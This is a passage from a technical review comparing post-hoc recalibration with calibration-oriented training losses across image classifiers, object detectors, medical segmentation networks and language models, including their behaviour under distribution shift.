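The last row of the table matters most for models with many uses. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on multiple-choice questions, then measured their average accuracy on five other benchmarks of reasoning and common sense. Accuracy barely changed with CALM but fell by 14 to 16 points with a form of label smoothing. With label smoothing, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 62.1% on the questions it was calibrated for but dropped from 71.3% to 55.8% on the other benchmarks. A check on the calibration task alone would have missed this drop. When they trained on general instructions instead, CALM also lowered accuracy, by 5.8 points for a version of Llama 3.1. A temperature applied only to the answer probabilities of one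 task can't affect other tasks, because the weights stay the same.

Their rule for choosing settings was also lenient. They chose the setting with the lowest ECE among those that kept accuracy above 80% of the original, so a model that started at 60% accuracy could fall to just above 48% and still qualify.

Recalibration also needs maintenance, because the correction is separate from the weights and has to stay matched to them. Khan and Misri found that none of 30 retrained versions of Laya contained a table of temperatures for the different kinds of question. The released version had one, but its temperature for questions with eleven or more options was 0.1006, which the software that runs the model raises to its minimum of 0.5. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits and so raises confidence. On 270 such questions, the model's average confidence was 94.7% and its accuracy 72.2%, so the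 stored correction was probably making the model more overconfident.

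## Direct comparisons on data like the training data

Several research groups have compared the two strategies on the same task with test data that resemble the training data, mainly in image classification, object detection and medical image segmentation. Recalibration does better in these experiments than papers on calibration losses often suggest, but its lead depends on how carefully the researchers fitted the correction.

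### Image classification

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks with four objectives: log loss, label smoothing, focal loss, and log loss with a penalty on large logits (the L1 penalty). They used a 32-layer ResNet on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an eight-layer convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a set of online posts to sort by topic. They chose each network's temperature on a validation set. The table gives the 15-bin ECE before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs.

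| Dataset | Log loss | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.030 → 0.007 | 0.018 → 0.014 | 0.019 → 0.012 | 0.010 → 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.064 → 0.010 | 0.027 → 0.025 | 0.029 → 0.027 | 0.030 → 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.195 → 0.014 | 0.023 → 0.014 | 0.081 → 0.039 | 0.023 → 0.021 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.208 → 0.031 | 0.059 → 0.052 | 0.133 → 0.027 | 0.038 → 0.038 |

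Before temperature scaling, training with log loss gives the worst ECE on every dataset. After scaling, it gives the best ECE on SVHN and CIFAR-10, practically ties with label smoothing on CIFAR-100, and does worse than the L1 penalty on 20 Newsgroups. When Wang and colleagues used histogram binning instead of temperature scaling, log loss gave the best ECE on all four datasets, though sometimes by a tiny margin.

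The relevant comparison for choosing between the two strategies is the scaled log-loss network against the other networks before scaling. The scaled network has the lowest ECE on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, its ECE is 0.010, compared with 0.027 for label smoothing, the next best. The calibration-oriented objectives also reduce accuracy in some cases. On 20 Newsgroups, focal loss had the lowest ECE before scaling, but its accuracy was 59.2%, against 72.9% for log loss.

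Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to a loss of information about how hard each input is. Suppose, for example, that a two-class network is right on 98% of easy inputs and 80% of hard ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. After training with log loss, its margins are 9.7 on easy inputs and 3.5 on hard ones. It is overconfident on both, with an ECE of 0.095, but a temperature of 2.5 corrects both and brings the ECE almost to zero.

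Now suppose a network with the same accuracy was trained with a penalty on confidence and has margins of 2.3 and 1.9. Its average confidence of 0.89 matches its accuracy, and its raw ECE is lower, at 0.07. But it is underconfident on easy inputs and overconfident on hard ones. A temperature can't fix this because it moves both confidences in the same direction. The best temperature is about 0.96, and it leaves the ECE at 0.07.

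Two experiments support this account. In the first, Wang and colleagues roughly measured each training image's difficulty by the epoch from which the network classified it correctly for the rest of training. With log loss, the largest logit varied widely between images, and differed between those learned early and those learned late. Label smoothing and the L1 penalty kept the largest logits in a narrow range where the two groups were hard to tell apart.

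In the second experiment, they searched for the best temperature on the test set itself after every epoch to find the lowest ECE that scaling could reach. With label smoothing, this minimum started to rise partway through training, around epoch 10 on CIFAR-10. Stronger smoothing made it rise earlier and further. They conjecture that the network learns the easy images first, and that the smoothing penalty then holds down its confidence on these while it is still fitting the hard ones.

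Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its raw ECE on the test data. This favours the penalties before scaling, so the plain network's lead over them is, if anything, understated. After scaling, this choice may put them at a disadvantage, because the strength with the best raw ECE may not be the best one to combine with a temperature. Another weakness is that they report only ECE and accuracy, with no proper scoring rule.

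If penalising confidence makes a network harder to recalibrate, encouraging confidence might make it easier. Wang and colleagues tested this with an inverse focal loss, $-(1+p_y)^\gamma \ln p_y$, which gives extra weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. Before temperature scaling, networks trained with this loss usually had higher ECE than networks trained with log loss. After scaling, they had lower ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but not on SVHN or 20 Newsgroups, where focal loss with $\gamma = 1$ did best.

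### Later tests of the 2021 result

Later work supports the result more strongly for label smoothing than for focal loss. In Wang and Zhang's 2024 study of over-compressed features, label smoothing did worse than standard training on CIFAR-100 after recalibration, but focal loss did better. So calibration-oriented objectives don't always make a network worse after recalibration.

Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) compared a smoothed network with a temperature-scaled one in the ResNet experiments described earlier. Unlike the 2021 study, theirs includes proper scoring rules.

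| Dataset | Log loss, label smoothing | Log loss, temperature scaling | Brier, label smoothing | Brier, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Temperature scaling has lower log loss than label smoothing on the two easier datasets but higher log loss on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is doubtful because, as explained earlier, the temperature there was probably far from optimal. The 2021 study's results also suggest this. Its ResNet had almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-100 as the 2026 network (64.6% against 65.0%), but temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.014, against 0.189 for the 2026 network.

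Label smoothing was also at a disadvantage because Kalampalikis and colleagues used a strength of 0.1 throughout. On a ten-class problem, this trains the network towards a confidence of 0.91, but the SVHN network was right 96% of the time. Its ECE was 0.071, more than twice the uncorrected network's 0.033. A smaller strength, or a temperature below 1 fitted afterwards, would probably have lowered its ECE.

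### Object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence. Researchers usually count a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Detection ECE (D-ECE) is calculated like ordinary ECE, but with the share of correct detections in each bin in place of accuracy.

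Papers on calibration losses for detectors had reported that these losses beat temperature scaling. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, reached the opposite conclusion after correcting several flaws in the earlier comparisons:

- The earlier papers fitted the correction on the wrong data. For detectors trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, they used images from another collection, Objects365. Kuzucu and colleagues repeated this with isotonic regression, and the D-ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.142. When they fitted the same method on held-out COCO images, it fell to 0.013.
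- They undertrained the baseline detector. On Cityscapes, a set of about 3,000 training images of street scenes, they used a schedule designed for COCO, which is about 40 times larger. With larger images and four times as many epochs, the plain detector's D-ECE fell from 0.138 to 0.029. Cal-DETR, the strongest of the calibration losses, went from 0.084 to 0.040 under the same change, so it no longer had an advantage.
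- They measured D-ECE only on detections with a confidence above 0.30, but measured accuracy on the top 100 detections in each image. Cal-DETR beat temperature scaling at the threshold of 0.30 and lost clearly at the other thresholds.
- Temperature scaling was the only recalibration method they tried. A detector's confidence is a yes-or-no probability for each box, so Platt scaling, which adds an intercept, is a more natural choice.

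The table shows D-ECE on COCO for Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. The last D-ECE column uses a threshold that Kuzucu and colleagues chose separately for each detector on held-out images. Average precision (AP) is the usual accuracy score for detectors, where higher is better.

| Method | D-ECE, threshold 0.30 | D-ECE, chosen threshold | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.128 | 0.150 | 44.1 |
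| MbLS (training loss) | 0.156 | 0.187 | 44.3 |
| TCD (training loss) | 0.124 | 0.144 | 44.0 |
| BPC (training loss) | 0.098 | 0.114 | 43.6 |
| Cal-DETR (training loss) | 0.087 | 0.097 | 44.4 |
| Platt scaling | 0.009 | 0.024 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.026 | 44.1 |

Kuzucu and colleagues also argue that a detector's confidence should reflect how well the box fits, so they defined an error that compares confidence with the IoU. Isotonic regression again had the lowest error, with 0.077 on COCO and 0.090 on Cityscapes, against 0.116 and 0.213 for Cal-DETR. Ordinary temperature scaling barely changed the error, even when fitted on the right data. It went from 0.127 to 0.125 on COCO and from 0.203 to 0.209 on Cityscapes. Much of the gain therefore came from the intercept, from fitting each class separately and from leaving out low-confidence detections.

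Isotonic regression's lead over Cal-DETR shrinks when errors can't cancel inside bins. On COCO, the average absolute gap between each detection's confidence and its IoU was 0.231 for isotonic regression and 0.246 for Cal-DETR. Recalibration can't remove all of this error because it gives two boxes with the same class and original confidence the same new confidence, even if their IoUs differ.

Recalibration also used labels that the training losses didn't. Kuzucu and colleagues split the original validation set in half, fitted the corrections on one half and tested on the other. The half used for fitting is about 2% as large as the COCO training set, so adding it to the training data would hardly have closed a D-ECE gap of 0.07. They don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs, which matters less for a gap this large than for the small differences between Platt scaling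 and isotonic regression.

They didn't recalibrate the detectors with training losses, so their results don't show whether the two strategies work better together. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, tried this on infrared drone images in which people take up less than 0.1% of the picture. They used BPC, one of the training losses in the table, which raises confidence on correct detections and lowers it on incorrect ones. BPC made calibration worse when "correct" was defined by the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. For example, calibration error in one of three groups of images rose from 0.069 to 0.076.

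The threshold is too strict for such small objects. If a box of 4 by 12 pixels is off by two pixels along its short side and one along its long side, its IoU is only 0.30, and the loss lowers the confidence of a detection that is visibly on target. Zhang and Su reduced the calibration error by replacing the IoU with a smoother measure of distance between boxes, and applying isotonic regression afterward reduced it further. This result comes from one detector on one kind of image, but it shows that a training loss can leave calibration error that recalibration then reduces.

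### Medical image segmentation

A segmentation network classifies every pixel of an image, or every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a scan. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* compares temperature scaling with a calibration loss on four public datasets of heart, abdomen, brain tumour and kidney scans. The loss is based on the average calibration error (ACE), which is like ECE but weights every bin equally instead of by its number of predictions. ECE would mostly reflect the many easy background voxels.

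The hard version of the loss assigns each voxel to a single bin, and the soft version spreads it over neighbouring bins. The table gives the mean per-scan ACE over the test scans, with the Dice score in brackets. Dice measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | No correction | Temperature scaling | Hard-binned loss | Soft-binned loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
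| ACDC (heart) | 0.136 (0.871) | 0.102 (0.871) | 0.101 (0.870) | 0.073 (0.864) |
| AMOS (abdomen) | 0.107 (0.883) | 0.093 (0.883) | 0.103 (0.881) | 0.087 (0.879) |
| BraTS (brain tumour) | 0.146 (0.905) | 0.135 (0.905) | 0.132 (0.905) | 0.102 (0.888) |
| KiTS (kidney) | 0.171 (0.859) | 0.145 (0.859) | 0.131 (0.863) | 0.109 (0.860) |

Temperature scaling and the hard-binned loss are about equally good overall. Temperature scaling is clearly better on AMOS, the hard-binned loss is better on KiTS, and they are close on the other two datasets. The soft-binned loss has the lowest ACE on all four datasets, 6% to 28% below temperature scaling, but it lowers the Dice score on three of them.

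The comparison favors the soft-binned loss because the networks were trained to reduce nearly the same quantity that the researchers measured, using the same 20 bins. On AMOS and KiTS, neither version of the loss significantly lowered ECE. The paper doesn't report log loss or Brier score, which could show whether the probabilities improved overall.

The temperature may also be poorly fitted. The researchers ran the Adam optimiser for one pass over the validation scans with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so changing the temperature by 0.5 takes about 500 steps. The validation splits had 10 to 51 scans, so the search could well have stopped too early.

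The paper argues that a training loss can use the full dataset. This matters more in medicine, where labelled scans are scarce, but the experiments don't test it. All the networks trained on the same scans and used the same validation split to choose which epoch to keep. Temperature scaling reused that split, so it needed no additional scans.

ACDC has 100 labelled scans for development, and 10 of them were used for validation. As a rough estimate, training on all 100 would raise the Dice score from 0.871 to about 0.878, if the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training scans. The soft-binned loss lowered the Dice score by about the same amount on this dataset. But a developer who trained on all 100 scans would have to fix the stopping epoch and the weight of the loss in advance, and the soft-binned loss is sensitive to its weight.

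A temperature fitted on few scans is less reliable. Ten scans contain millions of voxels, but voxels from the same patient tend to share the same errors, so the effective sample size is much closer to ten than to a million. Cross-fitting would help, but it requires training several networks.

### What a fair comparison requires

These studies suggest five requirements for comparing the two strategies:

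1. Both sides get the same total number of labels. If the recalibrated network gives up 10% of them for its correction, the other network should be free to train on that 10%.
2. The baseline is a properly recalibrated network, with the correction fitted on data like the test data. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* goes further and recommends comparing log loss only after giving every model its best temperature, because this can change the results considerably.
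3. Both sides get similar tuning effort, and nobody tunes on the test set. Wang and colleagues found that the best strength of a penalty varied between datasets, and that a small change could raise the ECE a lot.
4. The results include a proper scoring rule beside ECE. Otherwise a trivial method like the mean replacement of Chidambaram and Ge could win.
5. Each method has several training runs, so that readers can tell a real difference from chance.

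| Study | Which networks got a correction | Tuning | Proper scoring rule | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | All | Penalty strengths chosen on test data | None | 5 |
| Kuzucu and colleagues | Plain detectors only | Recommended settings for the losses, thresholds tuned on held-out data | None | No repeats reported |
| *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* | Plain network only | Fixed loss weight, one pass to fit the temperature | None | No repeats reported |
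| Kalampalikis and colleagues | Plain network only | Fixed smoothing strength, temperature probably poorly fitted | Log loss and Brier score | 5 |

None of the four studies meets the first requirement, because the networks with a calibration loss were not trained on the labels used for recalibration. This probably matters little for COCO, where the held-out share is tiny. It could matter for the heart scans, where a direct test would be simple to design. One network would train with ordinary losses on 90 scans and use the other ten to set its temperature. The second would train with the calibration loss on all 100, with the loss weight and number of epochs chosen by cross-validation on the same scans.

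## When deployment data differ from the calibration data

If accuracy in use differs from accuracy on the held-out split, a network's confidence will be off by the difference, even with a well-fitted temperature. In the running example, a temperature of 1.82 gives a confidence of 0.9, which matches the held-out accuracy. Suppose a hospital then buys a new scanner, and accuracy falls to 75% while every margin stays at 4. The corrected model is now 15 points overconfident, and the right temperature is now $4/\ln 3 \approx 3.64$.

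| Temperature | Confidence | ECE, old scanner | Log loss, old scanner | ECE, new scanner | Log loss, new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.982 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.232 | 1.018 |
| 1.82 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.325 | 0.150 | 0.655 |
| 3.64 | 0.750 | 0.150 | 0.398 | 0.000 | 0.562 |

The old temperature is wrong for the new scanner, but it moves the confidence in the right direction and removes about four fifths of the calibration error in the log loss. No single temperature is right for both scanners. Between 1.82 and 3.64, any change in temperature that improves calibration on one scanner worsens it on the other.

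### Three kinds of shift

The effect of a shift and the chance of repairing it depend on what has changed. Here $p(x)$ is the distribution of inputs and $p(y)$ gives the class frequencies.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Small correction that can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, $p(x)$ | The chance of each class for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$ | A refitted temperature or a reweighted fit |
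| Label shift | The class frequencies, $p(y)$ | The inputs within each class, $p(x \mid y)$ | One intercept per class |
| Concept shift | The relation, $p(y \mid x)$ | Possibly the inputs | A refit on new labels, which can't restore lost accuracy |

Covariate shift, as defined in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023), can make a calibrated classifier miscalibrated even though every input keeps its label. In the earlier example, the model always gets easy inputs right and gets hard ones right 80% of the time. The two kinds are equally common, and all inputs have a corrected confidence of 0.9. If 90% of the inputs in deployment are hard, accuracy falls to 82% and the model is eight percentage points overconfident.

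A retrained network that distinguishes the two kinds of input, giving them confidences of 1.0 and 0.8, would stay calibrated whatever the mix. So a network with lower refinement error can be better protected against covariate shift, and no correction to the frozen model's outputs can do the same.

Giving more weight to held-out examples that resemble the inputs in use can sometimes correct for covariate shift without new labels. In the example, each hard input would get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each easy one a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted accuracy is then 82%, and the fitted temperature rises from 1.82 to 2.64. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade answers, gives two conditions for this correction. The relation between inputs and labels must be unchanged, and the held-out split must cover every kind of input that occurs in use. Reweighting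 therefore cannot help if the split contains no images like the new scanner's.

A label shift needs a different correction. Suppose a test is calibrated in a clinic where half the patients have a disease, and it gives one patient an 80% chance of having it. If the hospital uses the same test for screening, where only 10% of people have the disease, the odds for the same result fall by a factor of nine, from 4:1 to 4:9, so the right probability is 31%. This correction subtracts $\ln 9$ from every logit margin, which Platt scaling can do with its intercept but temperature scaling can't, because it treats the two classes alike.

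Concept shift is the hardest case. If doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, some old labels become wrong, and neither reweighting nor new class frequencies can identify them. Refitting the temperature on new labels can correct the average confidence. But in the scanner example, log loss after refitting is still 0.562, compared with 0.325 before the shift, and the difference is refinement error.

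Refitting a temperature needs few new labels. With 300 labels, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 2.5 points, far less than the 15-point error to be corrected. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) tested text classifiers on posts from new social media platforms, using 625 labelled Reddit posts and 286 labelled Twitter posts for calibration. It found that retraining on labelled posts from the new platform restored the models' ability to distinguish the categories far better than recalibration did, and it recommends temperature scaling mainly for people who lack the resources to retrain.

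### Why fine-tuning on the old data has the same problem

The fine-tuning data contain no more information about the new scanner than the held-out split does. In the running example, label smoothing with a strength of 0.2 has the same effect as a temperature of 1.82, so it leaves the same 15-point error. The right strength for the new scanner would be 0.5, but this could not be determined from the training labels or a validation split from the old scanner.

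The two strategies may still differ under shift, because fine-tuning also changes the features. The network could learn to separate easy inputs from hard ones, which would help, or it could come to depend on details that only the old scanner produces, which would hurt. The slowly trained last layer lost much of its advantage on corrupted images, so good results on familiar data don't establish how well a method will work under shift.

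Papers that propose new training objectives often give distribution shift as a reason not to rely on recalibration, as Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) do in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*. Their method saves a copy of the network early in training, when it is better calibrated, and then penalises later predictions that differ from the copy's. They compare it on images with eleven other training methods but no recalibration method, so the results can't show whether recalibration or a new training objective copes better with shift.

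### 420 image classifiers under natural shifts

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two strategies on eight tasks in which the test images differ from the training images in realistic ways. Earlier studies had mostly used artificial corruptions such as added noise.

| Task | Classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
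| Living17 (photographs of animals) | 17 | Subpopulations within each class |
| Entity30 (photographs of objects and animals) | 30 | Subpopulations within each class |
| Tissue slides | 2 | Staining |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients, class frequencies |
| Retina photographs | 5 | Equipment, patients, class frequencies |
| Mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
| Wildlife cameras | 182 | Location, class frequencies |
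| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs replaced by sketches, paintings and clip art; class frequencies |

Four of the eight tasks combine a change in inputs with a change in class frequencies, so the results can't show how each kind of shift acts alone.

They trained every network with one of five objectives: log loss, label smoothing, an entropy penalty, focal loss, or label smoothing and the entropy penalty together. Of the 420 networks, 240 started from random weights and used six architectures. The other 180 started from foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2, which are pretrained on very large datasets for many uses. The total of 420 means there was one training run per combination, so the evidence rests on consistency across tasks and architectures.

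They then applied ten recalibration methods, including temperature scaling, isotonic regression and energy-based scaling, which sets each input's temperature from the overall size of its logits. They fitted each method on unshifted validation images and measured ECE and Brier score on shifted and unshifted test images.

After recalibration, no training objective consistently beat ordinary log loss. For nearly all the recalibration methods, significance tests showed no difference between objectives. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise that training doesn't need a calibration objective if the model will be recalibrated.

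Without recalibration, the training objective had a large effect on calibration under shift. Among the networks trained from scratch, label smoothing combined with the entropy penalty had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was about half that of log loss. Neither penalty was as consistent alone. Balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, was similar for all the objectives, so the better Brier scores probably came mostly from better confidence estimates.

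### Recalibration with unrelated images

The most effective addition to recalibration was a small set of images that had nothing to do with the task. For temperature scaling, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as there are held-out examples.
2. Give each one a label that spreads the probability evenly over all $K$ classes, so that every class gets $1/K$.
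3. Fit the temperature on the held-out examples and the texture images together.

Roschewitz and colleagues used the same texture images for every task, including those involving mammograms and tissue slides, and the method worked whether or not the textures resembled the task's own images. For networks trained from scratch, adding the textures significantly improved calibration under shift. With the textures included, the choice of recalibration method made no significant difference. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as energy-based scaling, a method designed for shift.

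Suppose that in the running example the held-out split has 1,000 examples, all with a margin of 4, and the model is right on 900 of them. Now add 100 texture images with the same margin to the fit. Each counts as half right because its label is split evenly between the two classes. The fitted confidence is then (900 + 50)/1,100 = 0.864, and the temperature rises from 1.82 to 2.17.

| Fitted on | Confidence | ECE, old scanner | ECE, new scanner | Log loss, old scanner | Log loss, new scanner |
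|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples only | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.150 | 0.325 | 0.655 |
| Held-out examples and textures | 0.864 | 0.036 | 0.114 | 0.331 | 0.608 |

The texture images contain no information about the new scanner and can help only by changing the temperature. They raise it by a fixed amount, which lowers the network's confidence much as label smoothing does. This helps because shifts usually make networks overconfident.

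On five of the eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found a trade-off between calibration on shifted and unshifted images. Recalibration with textures sometimes had a substantially higher error on the unshifted images, so it is better to leave the textures out when no shift is expected.

The combined training penalty gives similar protection without a held-out fit. The raw outputs of networks trained with it did not differ significantly from those of any network recalibrated with textures. This doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good, but it suggests that training can provide the same protection as recalibration.

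The way Roschewitz and colleagues chose the share of texture images may have tilted the comparison towards recalibration. They set the strengths of the training penalties by their average results on unshifted data, reasoning that nobody has the shifted data in advance. But they settled on a tenth as the share of texture images after comparing results for different shares on both shifted and unshifted data. The best share varied between tasks, so a developer with only unshifted data couldn't have found it exactly.

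Most of the findings also held for networks that started from foundation models. These networks are the study's closest test of calibration fine-tuning, because each objective was used to continue training an already trained network. The combined penalty again gave the best raw calibration under shift on six of eight tasks, often with worse calibration on unshifted data. Temperature scaling with textures had the best average over shifted and unshifted data on six of the eight.

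Networks fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, regardless of the recalibration method. Their Brier scores were better partly because they were more accurate, but their ECE was also lower. A vision transformer that started from DINOv2 was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, so the improvement came from pretraining rather than size.

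In ensembles that averaged the probabilities of three networks, adding texture images often made calibration worse on both shifted and unshifted images. Averaging already lowers confidence where the networks disagree, so adding textures may have lowered it too much. For ensembles, the researchers recommend ordinary temperature scaling of each network before averaging.

### When the network starts out underconfident

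Under shift, a correction that lowers confidence tends to help even if it is too small, but one that raises confidence can do harm. Suppose a network has a margin of 1.5 on every input and is right on 90% of the held-out split. Its confidence is 0.818, so the fitted temperature is 0.68, which raises confidence to 0.9. If accuracy in use falls to 75%, the corrected network is 15 points overconfident, while the uncorrected one would be about seven points overconfident.

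Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this pattern in recent image networks. They compared three newer designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin) on ImageNet, and fitted four recalibration methods on a tenth of its validation images. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, had earlier reported that the most recent models were among the best calibrated. On unshifted images, Hekler and colleagues instead found that the newer models were worse calibrated, because they were systematically underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for ViT.

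The newer models' raw calibration improved when the data shifted. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by ImageNet's original method, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The same happened as Hekler and colleagues increased the severity of artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. Accuracy fell faster than confidence, which offset part of the newer models' initial underconfidence.

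Recalibration removed the underconfidence that had protected calibration under shift. At the two highest levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction. For ConvNeXt, recalibration still improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older network misclassifies them. Recalibration helped on both datasets for ResNet and ViT, which are generally overconfident. Even after a harmful correction, the newer models usually had a lower ECE under shift than the older ones, so these results are no reason to prefer an older network.

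These results fit those of Roschewitz and colleagues. Texture images, the combined training penalty and the newer models' training all lower confidence on familiar data, and all three give better calibration when accuracy drops. The cause of the newer models' underconfidence is still unknown. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation as possible causes, but did not vary them separately.

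The pattern also depends on the data. When they fine-tuned the same kinds of networks on medical images, the newer designs no longer behaved unusually. On skin images with artificial corruptions, ECE rose with the error rate for every architecture. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet comes from extensive pretraining on similar images, not from the networks' design.

### Frozen features under shift

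In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested how well a fitted temperature keeps a classifier calibrated under distribution shift when the whole backbone is frozen. They trained a linear probe on the features of each of 16 pretrained image encoders, many of them made for satellite images. They fitted a temperature on 400 clean images and tested on images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur.

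Under medium cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. The satellite encoders' ECE was 0.400 without a correction and 0.403 with a temperature fitted on the clean split. The probes were already well calibrated on clean images, with an average ECE of about 0.036, so there was almost no miscalibration for the temperature to correct. The encoders' ranking by clean ECE was also almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud, so a developer couldn't have chosen the most robust one from clean data.

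A Gaussian-process probe, which estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but its ECE on clean images was about 0.108, three times that of the linear probe. Texture images showed the same trade-off. On clean images, the networks became more accurate when they abstained on the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence. Under severe shift this gain fell to zero because confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, and fitting a temperature on fresh labels could do little about that.

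Lehmann and colleagues never fine-tuned an encoder, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning would have done better. In an earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared the accuracy, but not the calibration, of full fine-tuning and a linear probe on ten distribution shifts. On average, fine-tuning was more accurate than the probe on familiar data (85% versus 83%) but less accurate on shifted data (59% versus 66%). Their explanation is that fine-tuning starts with a random last layer, and while this layer is still learning, the backbone changes the features of the training inputs. The features of unfamiliar inputs change less, so the last layer no longer suits them. Training a probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network avoided most of the problem.

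In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) measured calibration for the same three procedures, averaged over three runs. The table gives the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, first on familiar data and then on shifted data.

| Task | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
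| CIFAR-10 | 0.041 → 0.130 | 0.033 → 0.077 | 0.048 → 0.114 |
| DomainNet, from sketches | 0.036 → 0.074 | 0.163 → 0.362 | 0.043 → 0.110 |
| Living17 | 0.069 → 0.088 | 0.113 → 0.071 | 0.022 → 0.126 |

No procedure is best in every case, and accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. On Living17, full fine-tuning had the lowest accuracy on shifted data (71.7%) but the best calibration, while fine-tuning after a probe had the highest accuracy (82.6%) and the worst calibration. None of the three procedures includes a calibration objective.

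Oh and colleagues found a similar result for CLIP, which can classify images from written class names without task-specific training. Several fine-tuning methods designed for robustness, including training a probe and then fine-tuning, made CLIP more accurate on five shifted versions of ImageNet but worse calibrated than before fine-tuning.

Their own method includes an objective meant to help calibration. It trains the network to agree with a running average of its earlier weights, and it encourages varied image features. On the same five datasets, the method had better accuracy and ECE than the other methods. A theorem motivates the design by bounding the calibration error on shifted data by the error on familiar data plus several other terms. One of these is $d/\sigma_{\min}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of their correlation matrix.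 Since $\sigma_{\min}$ can't exceed 1, the bound is always at least $d$, while the error itself is at most 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in practice, and the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

Fitting only a few parameters can still harm calibration on different data if the fit uses training data. CoOp, a method for adapting CLIP, keeps the network frozen and trains only a short prompt that goes before each class name. *M-PFT* (2026) reports that CLIP's average ECE over ten datasets rose from 0.044 to 0.126 after this training, measured on classes absent from the prompt's training data. In a comparison of language models in *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), a correction applied after training had the lowest ECE on familiar data and under small shifts. Training that models uncertainty in the weights did better on three of four large shifts, but its ECE there was still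 between 0.111 and 0.165.

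## Language models: frozen probes against fine-tuning

A language model can answer a question with any piece of text, so there is no fixed list of classes to calibrate. Researchers instead build a classifier that takes the question and the model's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Confidence here means that probability. A person, a matching rule or another language model labels each answer right or wrong.

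A natural first measure of a language model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. This works fairly well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. For free text it can mislead, because the model splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer. Suppose a model always names the right city but writes "New York City" 60% of the time and "NYC" the other 40%. Its probability for either wording is at most 0.6, although it is never wrong. Long answers also get lower probabilities than short ones, whether or not they are correct.

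In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Anthropic researchers asked models whether their own answers were true and used the probability of "True" as the confidence. They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question at all, but these predictions were poorly calibrated on new tasks.

There are three main ways to get a calibrated confidence:

- Rescale a probability that the model already gives, such as its probability for "True". This takes one or two fitted numbers.
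- Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal features of the frozen model.
- Fine-tune the weights, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

LoRA keeps each large weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices that training can change:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

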